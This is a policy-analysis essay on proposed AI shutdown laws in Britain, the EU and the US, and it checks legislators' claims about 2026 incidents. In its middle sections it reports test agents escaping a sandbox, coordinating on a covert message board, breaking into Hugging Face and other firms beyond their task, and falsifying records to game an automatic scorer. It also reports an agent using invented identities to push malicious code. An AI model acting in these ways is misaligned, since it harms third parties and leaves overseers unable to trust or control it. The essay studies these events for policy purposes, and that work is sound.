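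His claim that no such power exists is partly right. No British law specifically provides for switching off a data centre because of what an AI system in it is doing. But under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as by disrupting energy supplies, communications or health services. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including taking or destroying property. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

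A government facing the hospital attack could very probably use that Act to order the data centre to close. It could act sooner than under Sobel's clause, because the Act covers an emergency that is "about to occur". The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister direct Ofcom to suspend or restrict a telecommunications service to protect public safety or national security. This could cut some of a data centre's connections while its machines kept running.

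Part 4 of the cyber bill adds another power, letting the Secretary of State issue directions for national security purposes, as the government explained in the February committee debate. Sobel's clause explicitly mentions shutdown, but whether a Part 4 direction could close a data centre would depend on how widely the courts read the power. Sobel's clause is also stricter about openness, because its seven-day report has no exception for national security. Ministers intend to lay Part 4 directions before Parliament by default, but a letter from the minister, which an MP read out in committee, made such an exception, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

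So Britain has some power to act, but it is unprepared in the way Sobel describes. Under the 2004 Act, officials would have to draft the regulations during the crisis, and no data centre would have been required to install equipment or rehearse a shutdown beforehand.

### The Commons debate of 16 June

Two weeks later, the whole House of Commons considered the clause along with many other proposed changes to the bill. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel mentioned his degree in information systems, then explained what data centres do and argued that having them in Britain lets the government regulate them.

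Melanie Ward, the Labour MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy, supported the clause in detail. She warned that superintelligent systems could act outside human control and in ways people do not understand. "We must be able to switch off those systems if we need to," she said, "but currently we cannot" (Hansard (2026), the official record of debates). Ward also argued that kill switches would give Britain sovereign control over the most dangerous risks from AI, and would cost very little compared with a major cyber-attack. She gave no estimate, and the equipment is not the only expense, because closing a data centre also stops every other service running there.

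Ward described the seven-day report correctly but was less exact about court review. She said any operator who received an order would have an immediate right to a High Court review. The clause gives operators that right when officials step in to enforce the rules, but does not mention challenges to the original order. An operator might still seek ordinary judicial review, the procedure for challenging government decisions in court.

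Another MP also backed last-resort powers over data centres. A cyber-attack in 2020 had cut off online public services for about 135,000 residents in the MP's area. Both speakers saw the danger as partly familiar, because attackers had already disabled British public services and AI might make that easier.

Much of the talk of kill switches that day was about people disabling equipment remotely, not about AI escaping control. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, warned that devices imported from China and elsewhere contained kill switches that could devastate British industry. Other members mentioned Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark that might be vulnerable to remote shutdown. Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, said the American manufacturer John Deere had locked tractors that Russian forces stole from Ukraine. In these examples, someone other than the user could operate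 the switch. Sobel's proposal has a similar weakness, because anyone who took over the minister's secure channel could use it to shut down British data centres. His clause requires the channel to be secure but leaves the details to later regulations.

The Commons did not vote on new clause 12. It voted on three other proposals and rejected them all, including one for a national strategy on reliance on foreign technology, which lost by 255 votes to 77. It then passed the bill without a recorded vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Sobel's clause would have had little chance without the government's support, since Labour's majority had comfortably defeated the other proposals.

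### The Lords try again and the government refuses

In the House of Lords, where members can propose changes to bills passed by the Commons, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to create what he called a "vital safety net". He wanted a democratically accountable way to "halt a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", and stressed that the government would use it only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, which draws on BBC reporting.

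Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill that would, in the BBC's words, "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI". Britain would be the first country in the G7 group of large economies to do that. The bill would cover the training of new models, which new clause 12 left out, and would be closer to Sanders's proposed ban than to Lieu and Moran's kill switch. But bills from individual MPs seldom become law unless the government gives them time and support.

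On Friday 11 September, Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea of a kill switch. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its main reason was that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if the same systems remained available elsewhere or if people developed them abroad, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of the BBC's report. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, made the same argument more bluntly about systems "created in the US".

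This is a good argument against relying on a British off switch to prevent superintelligence, but a weaker one against the emergency power in Sobel's clause, which would let a minister stop one system or close one building, not turn off AI in general. If an agent in a British data centre were locking doctors out of hospital records, stopping it would help the hospitals even if a copy of the model existed in California. An attacker might soon start again from another country, but in the meantime the hospitals could disconnect and repair their systems.

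Critics outside government argued that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" because British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee and a former engineer, had made a similar point in June. She cited the American order that withdrew foreigners' access to an Anthropic model as evidence that a decision abroad could disrupt British public services. A British power to switch systems off would not protect the country from losing access to AI it rents from abroad.

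### From "doomerism" to a "tipping point"

The government's position shifted during the autumn. On 1 October the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between it and "boomerism", or uncritical enthusiasm, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). A week later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

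The government did change the cyber bill, but in a different direction. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. In June, MPs had discussed a narrower proposal to send technical information about such incidents within 72 hours to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that a government clause tabled that month would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

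Inspection powers partly address the government's objection to the kill switch, because they are meant to cover developers abroad. They could also give a minister the evidence needed before ordering a shutdown. But a foreign company might refuse to cooperate, and finding a fault won't help in an emergency unless someone has already prepared a way to stop the system.

By 30 November the Prime Minister sounded much closer to Sobel. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and called for international agreement on four guardrails. The first, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was that AI does what people want and that they "can tell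 when it is going wrong and step in". The others were openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

The first guardrail can work only if someone is able to "step in", but the announcement did not include a British power to do so. It covered the cyber bill's provisions on data centres, reporting attacks within 24 hours and fines, but not shutdowns. An international agreement would answer the objection that dangerous systems can run in other countries, but reaching one takes much longer than passing a clause, and each country would still need a way to carry it out.

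The bill was not yet law at the end of November. The Commons had considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports, and the government still planned another amendment on whether the rules should cover its own services. In one vote that day, MPs rejected a Conservative-backed change to a Lords amendment by 278 to 93. No Labour MP voted for it, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). With Labour MPs this united, a shutdown power could hardly get into the bill unless ministers changed their minds.

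### Europe's stop button

The European Parliament had discussed kill switches nearly a decade earlier. In February 2017 it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, led by the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux. An annex advised designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. Parliament acknowledged in the resolution that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, and asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose legislation. The resolution did not bind manufacturers.

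In April 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, a dozen members of the European Parliament called for a world summit on how to govern and control very powerful AI. They included Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania, who were leading the Parliament's work on the EU AI Act.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, the person in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous, for example if it makes a machine drop a heavy load.

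Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends mainly on what it is used for, not on how capable it is. The category includes certain uses in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore need a stop button, while the furniture company's customer-service agent probably would not, even if it ran on one of the most capable models. The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

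Article 14 also differs from Sobel's clause in who controls the button. It gives control to the person supervising one system at a company or public body, and gives no minister an emergency power. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. That could end public access in Europe, but it would not stop the developer from using the model internally or people from running open-weight copies they have already downloaded.

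## Which events were legislators reacting to, and did they describe them correctly?

Most of the evidence in these debates came from two events in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an order about foreign nationals, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline worldwide. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) used both events to argue for his kill-switch bill. His article, dated 14 August, makes specific claims that can be checked against what the companies and outside investigators have published.

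### The test and the break-in

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", arbitrary data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some were impossible because the specified weakness did not offer a way in, which the test's makers had not realised.

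The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but OpenAI let them install software from a shared internal package store, which was connected to the internet. From May onwards, during training runs, agents that were meant to work alone left notes for one another in the store and found ways to reach the internet through it.

The largest episode started on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board there. Three investigators for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

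OpenAI's models got in using login credentials exposed on the public internet and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

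### Who noticed, and how they stopped it

Hugging Face's monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described an autonomous attacker, but the company did not yet know whose model was behind it. Its engineers had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The engineers got help instead from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model of the kind that worries some legislators.

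OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The new message board appeared on 8 July.

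On 19 July another alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's own network, where agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face and blocked the test from running. By 23 July the company had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model. On 29 July it shut down another, little-used version that it had found in the meantime. OpenAI stopped the test quickly once it decided to, but it took ten days from the alert to account for every version of the model inside the company.

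### What the later accounts changed

OpenAI (2026) first described the model mainly responsible as a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggested that the public would soon be using it. A week later, OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The original statement said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July alert, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its systems six days before it.

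The public did not learn that the agents had cooperated until OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, as Fortune (2026) reported. The explanation of the agents' goal also changed. In July OpenAI said the models had gone to Hugging Face to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, which it did not, and most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI concluded that the agents broke into another company "for no improvement on evaluation score."

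The outside investigation has limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators said no removal affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They had to rely heavily on AI to sort through the transcripts. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded, so the account of the missed alerts comes only from OpenAI. There is little reason to think OpenAI invented an account that embarrasses it, but the account may be incomplete.

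### Other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

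Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. It blamed a mistake by Irregular that gave a model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Irregular said no sandbox escape had occurred, eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reported. Google disclosed a case in September. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) reported that Google's Gemini models had got into three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular. Google had known since July but did not disclose it until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of such cases.

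OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while those at Anthropic, Meta and Google went through an opening that people had left by mistake. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* describes these as different problems. Checking the network connection before the test would have prevented the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because nobody knew about the flaw they used.

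Later disclosures also showed that models from Anthropic and Google had already broken into real organisations' systems in April and May. Trahan's suggestion that the Hugging Face attack could be the first in a series of accidents was therefore wrong, but in July hardly anyone knew about the earlier break-ins.

The developers responded in part by pausing training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic halted outside security tests of unreleased models. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in the same kind of training. No law required either company to do this.

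### Was the sandbox sealed?

Lieu wrote that a sandbox is "supposed to be a sealed environment with guardrails and no internet access." That is a fair description of a sandbox's purpose, and he correctly concluded that a sandbox built to contain a model had failed to do so. But OpenAI had not sealed this one completely. It had deliberately left a route to the package store, which the agents used to escape.

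OpenAI had also removed many of the guardrails, though a reader of Lieu's article could easily think that the agents had beaten every protection the company has. OpenAI later estimated that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It made both estimates after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well its safeguards work. Even so, the incident is better evidence about powerful models with few protections than about the products people use.

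A Senate letter sent to Meta a week before Lieu's article was more precise on this point. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked whether the design of Meta's test, including the removal of safeguards, had created incentives for the model's behaviour, and how likely similar behaviour was with the normal safeguards in place. These questions allow that the testers may have caused part of the problem, and the answers would help a legislator decide whether to regulate tests, products or both.

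### Did the models act without malice?

Lieu wrote that the model "was just trying to finish its homework." The evidence supports his view that it acted without malice, if malice means a wish to do harm. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud service used a mode that simulates the action without carrying it out. Anthropic likewise found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

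The homework comparison understates what the agents did, though. Researchers can read an agent's chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. This text is imperfect evidence of what drives the model, but here it is often explicit. One OpenAI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents generally recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. The falsifications they saw were small trials aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reported that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but even small trials of this kind go beyond finishing an assigned task.

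In a separate test at Britain's AI Security Institute in late July, an agent did try to deceive people. It used invented identities in a failed attempt to persuade the maintainers of a real software project to accept malicious code, as Willison recounts. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and could not tell how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

Lieu then asked what happens when someone gives a model bad intent. The question is reasonable because the agents in the incident showed what such models can do without anyone directing them to attack, and OpenAI expects other people to use similar abilities deliberately.

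### Will such models "stop at nothing"?

Lieu's first lesson from the incident was that advanced models are relentless and "will stop at nothing to complete a task." Considerable evidence supports this. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

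But some agents refused. After reading about the intrusion, one wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's real owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea. A claim about what advanced models "will" do has to be true of these agents too.

The three models in Anthropic's incidents also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The package ran on 15 real systems before the public registry hosting it took it down. The newest model, an internal research version, stopped once it found evidence that its target was real. Google said Gemini had also ended each intrusion when it determined that the company was real. Anthropic cautioned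 that three incidents are not a controlled experiment, and both companies have an interest in describing their newer models favourably. But the cases in which a model stopped show that "stop at nothing" is an exaggeration.

The phrase "stop at nothing" is particularly misleading if a reader takes it to include resisting a shutdown. In the account of its response, OpenAI mentions no agent trying to prevent staff from ending its run. Investigators could not establish why activity on the agents' message board fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July. The agents did rebuild the board after OpenAI wiped it, which shows persistence at their tasks. Whether models try to avoid being switched off is a separate question, which researchers have studied in laboratory experiments.

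Lieu's analogy in the same article is more accurate. He wrote that if he sends his son to buy milk with $4 and it costs $5, the boy comes home without milk and does not rob a bank. Many of the ExploitGym agents were in a similar position because they could not complete their tasks honestly. OpenAI now says it will train models to report such a task as broken, ask for clarification or stop safely, which addresses the agents' conduct directly, before anyone needs to shut them down.

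### Does a failed sandbox show the need for a kill switch?

Lieu's argument depends on this step, and the incident supports only part of it. OpenAI already had a shutdown mechanism, so a law that only required one would not have addressed Lieu's complaint that too many machines have "a gas pedal and no brake." The company could have ended the test on 27 June, when its staff looked at the activity and decided that they did not need to. In July the agents kept working for days because the relevant monitors were not running and nobody at the company had understood what was happening.

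Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos said the episode was more about containment than about an attacker, and argued that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Sophos has a commercial reason to say this because it sells security products, but the missed alerts are consistent with this argument.

OpenAI's planned changes to its procedures include clearer rules about who can stop a run and who may restart it. After the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen automatically. So Lieu was right that the ability to stop a model matters, and the late discovery of one more version on 29 July is a good argument for testing that ability in advance. But the larger failure came earlier, in detection and in the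 decision to let the test continue.

Lieu also predicted that adequate guardrails will get harder to build as models get smarter. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since the company reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable. But Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped. Greater ability makes a model harder to contain, but better training may make it less likely to test its containment, and the events of 2026 don't show which effect will be stronger.

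His smaller factual errors have understandable sources. He wrote that the model had carried out tens of thousands of actions, while Hugging Face recorded about 17,600, most of which failed. Hugging Face had used the same loose phrase in its first disclosure. He said the model wanted an answer key, as OpenAI had said in July, and the more accurate explanation came out 12 days after his article. He also listed Anthropic's and Meta's incidents as cases of models "going rogue." He correctly described what the models did, but "rogue" doesn't fit well for a model that people had told to attack a target and had mistakenly connected to the internet.

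### The export-control order of June

The earlier event is harder to check because the government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

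The order arrived on Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of Anthropic's statement, the concern was a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity.

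American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, so an export rule could apply to people inside the United States. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the rule covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American tourist in Paris. The company had no way to check its users' nationalities on that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone late the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported, and left its other models running.

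The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, 18 days after issuing it. The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, but not that the government could stop a model completely. As Anthropic described the order, the company's American employees could still use the models. A similar order to OpenAI in July would have cut off customers and foreign staff, but the test agents on OpenAI's own servers would have kept running.

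### Rozenshtein's objection

Alan Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare that the United States had demonstrated a kill switch for frontier AI without a doctrine for when to use it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his case. The legal basis was uncertain because it is unsettled whether giving someone remote access to a model, but not its weights, counts as an "export".

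The government and Anthropic also disputed the facts. The government said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a way to bypass the safeguards, and that this bypass enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic said this was a narrow weakness that regulators already knew about and competing models shared. There was no independent technical standard or process for deciding who was right. Rozenshtein thought this especially worrying because the government was openly antagonistic towards Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, 2026). He wanted Congress to write a proper legal framework.

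Anthropic came close to agreeing with him. The company called the order a likely "misunderstanding" but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier, with protections against arbitrary use. The dispute was therefore mainly about the evidence and the procedure.

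"Kill switch" describes the order's effect better than what it required. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* emphasises that the directive did not require a general shutdown. If Anthropic had kept records of its users' citizenship, it could have continued serving Americans, including any who knew how to get round the safeguards. The government therefore can't count on a similar order causing a general shutdown, because the company involved may have those records.

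Officials could answer that the improvised order worked within a day, that the department withdrew it in less than three weeks, and that a statutory process with hearings might be slower. Speed would matter a great deal if the danger was real. But the government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was real.

### Lieu's short version of June

In his August article, Lieu wrote that the directive "resulted in" the two models going offline. This is accurate because it doesn't claim that the government ordered a worldwide shutdown. But he didn't mention that the directive concerned foreign nationals, so a reader cannot tell why the effect was so broad. Chi Onwurah came closer to the order's terms in the Commons in June, describing an American order that withdrew foreigners' access.

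Lieu also presented the government's claim as a finding, saying the government had "concluded" that the models' guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. He did not mention that Anthropic disputed this, or that the Commerce Department had lifted the order more than six weeks before his article appeared.

He complained that the law offered no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world." This overstates the gap, because an order limited to foreign nationals was, on paper, a partial restriction. His underlying criticism is sound and matches Rozenshtein's. Officials had used a trade law written for other purposes, and they had no defined level of risk that would justify acting and no agreed series of milder steps to try first.

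Lieu said the episode "proves my point." It supports the half of his bill that would let a named official order restrictions under set rules. It gives much less support to the half that would require companies to build a way to withdraw a model, because Anthropic already had one and used it the same day.

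## What would the proposed US shutdown laws require?

Lieu's office published a U.S. House of Representatives draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out this order of events, but its headline is wrong, because Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. The House record lists it as H.R. 9917. The drafters probably did not have the incident in mind when they wrote the definitions, and some of those definitions fit it badly.

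The bill would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Most of its duties would take effect only after the Secretary of Homeland Security had written rules for them. The Secretary would have 90 days to do this, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence agency. The draft refers only to "the Agency", which Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* identifies as CISA. The Secretary's power to give emergency orders does not depend on the rules and would apply as soon as the bill became law.

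### Who would have to comply

A company comes under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that contains one.
- It offers that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

An AI system is "covered" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. An organisation that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

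The revenue condition doesn't make clear whether "such technology" means one model or all of a company's large models. If it means one model, the law wouldn't cover the developer of a model launched this June until January at the earliest, because that model earned nothing last year. Developers replace their models every few months, so by then the company might be selling a successor. A court would probably count all of a company's large models together, because the narrower reading would leave almost nobody to regulate.

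The amount of computing needed to reach the cost threshold will also change as prices change. Suppose renting one specialised chip costs $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on 50,000 chips. If the price falls to $1, a competitor can do an equally large training run for $50 million, and the law won't apply to it.

Lieu and Moran speak of developers, but the bill also covers companies that run someone else's model. A cloud provider that earned $500 million by reselling access to another firm's model would need its own way to stop that model, which makes sense because the copy runs on the provider's machines. A company that only publishes weights probably falls outside the bill, as Lieu has acknowledged. But the Secretary must revise both definitions every year and consider how companies make their weights available, so a later rule could try to include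 open-weight models.

### What companies would have to be able to do

The rules would require each company to be able to stop inference, revoke user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the technology down. Each company would also have to be able to suspend a "use pattern" that it or the Secretary considers risky. A company might, for example, need to cut off everyone who was using its model to scan hospital networks for weak passwords, while continuing to serve other customers.

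The list does not include halting a training run. The bill itself would not require a company to test its switch before an emergency, though the Secretary's rules could. CISA would have 180 days after the bill became law to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The binding rules would be due three months before those standards.

A clause on minor faults weakens the duty further. A failure to comply caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency could argue that it had just discovered a technical defect and had 30 days to repair it.

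The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing a model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital that uses the model to check prescriptions would benefit from the backup. The Secretary would also have to consider the danger that using these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could still leave all the measures out of the rules.

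### Reports, orders and fines

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is slow for a law about emergencies. OpenAI connected its test to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August. On 29 July, six days before that deadline, the company shut down the last version of the model that it found. Officials might hear of an incident sooner from the victim or the press, but the bill does not require anyone to warn them earlier.

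If the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The company must then preserve the weights and the log of what the system did, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and the Secretary must report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for an order.

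The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. A model could therefore be offline for a week before the request is resolved. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and nothing in the bill prevents it from going on the first day and asking the judges to suspend the order.

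The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million for disobeying an emergency order. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so the higher fine would be ruinous. A company earning $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, might find paying the fine cheaper than complying. The Attorney General could then ask a court to order compliance, and defying a court has more serious consequences than a fine.

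### What counts as an incident

The emergency power depends on the definition of a covered incident. It means any of these events, if it happens outside red-teaming or "other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
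- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system pursues an unintended goal outside testing. The bill gives examples, none of which requires harm to result: acting against instructions where critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context" is involved, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

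### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

OpenAI's agents broke into another company to learn how an automatic scorer worked, which nobody at OpenAI intended. That satisfies the central part of the loss-of-control definition. The case that the incident qualifies in other ways is weaker. Nobody died, nobody has estimated the damage at close to $100 million, and OpenAI did not report any agent interfering with a shutdown. Some agents falsified records, but it is debatable whether the scorer they were trying to fool is a "monitoring mechanism".

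The harder problem is the exception for testing. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that everything the agents did in July resulted from a run of ExploitGym, which is a structured test. The government could reply that the test took place in OpenAI's sandbox and that Hugging Face's servers weren't part of it. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government, because it covers only testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled.

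The government has the better argument. The exception exists to let companies provoke bad behaviour where it can do no harm, and that reason no longer applies once the agents are inside somebody else's computers. A judge could still rule the other way. A one-line amendment limiting the exception to effects that stay inside the test environment would settle the question.

The government would find it harder to apply the bill to the break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models. Those models had instructions to attack a target, so it is less clear that they pursued an unintended goal. If a court accepted the companies' reading, the 15-day deadline would not apply, even though it looks like a remedy for late disclosures such as Google's. Even if the deadline did apply, the public might have learned nothing, because the bill exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information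 laws.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion worth of computing power on a model that only its own engineers use, and the model gains access to its own weights without permission. The bill lists this as an example of loss of control, but whether anyone must report it depends on what else the company sells.

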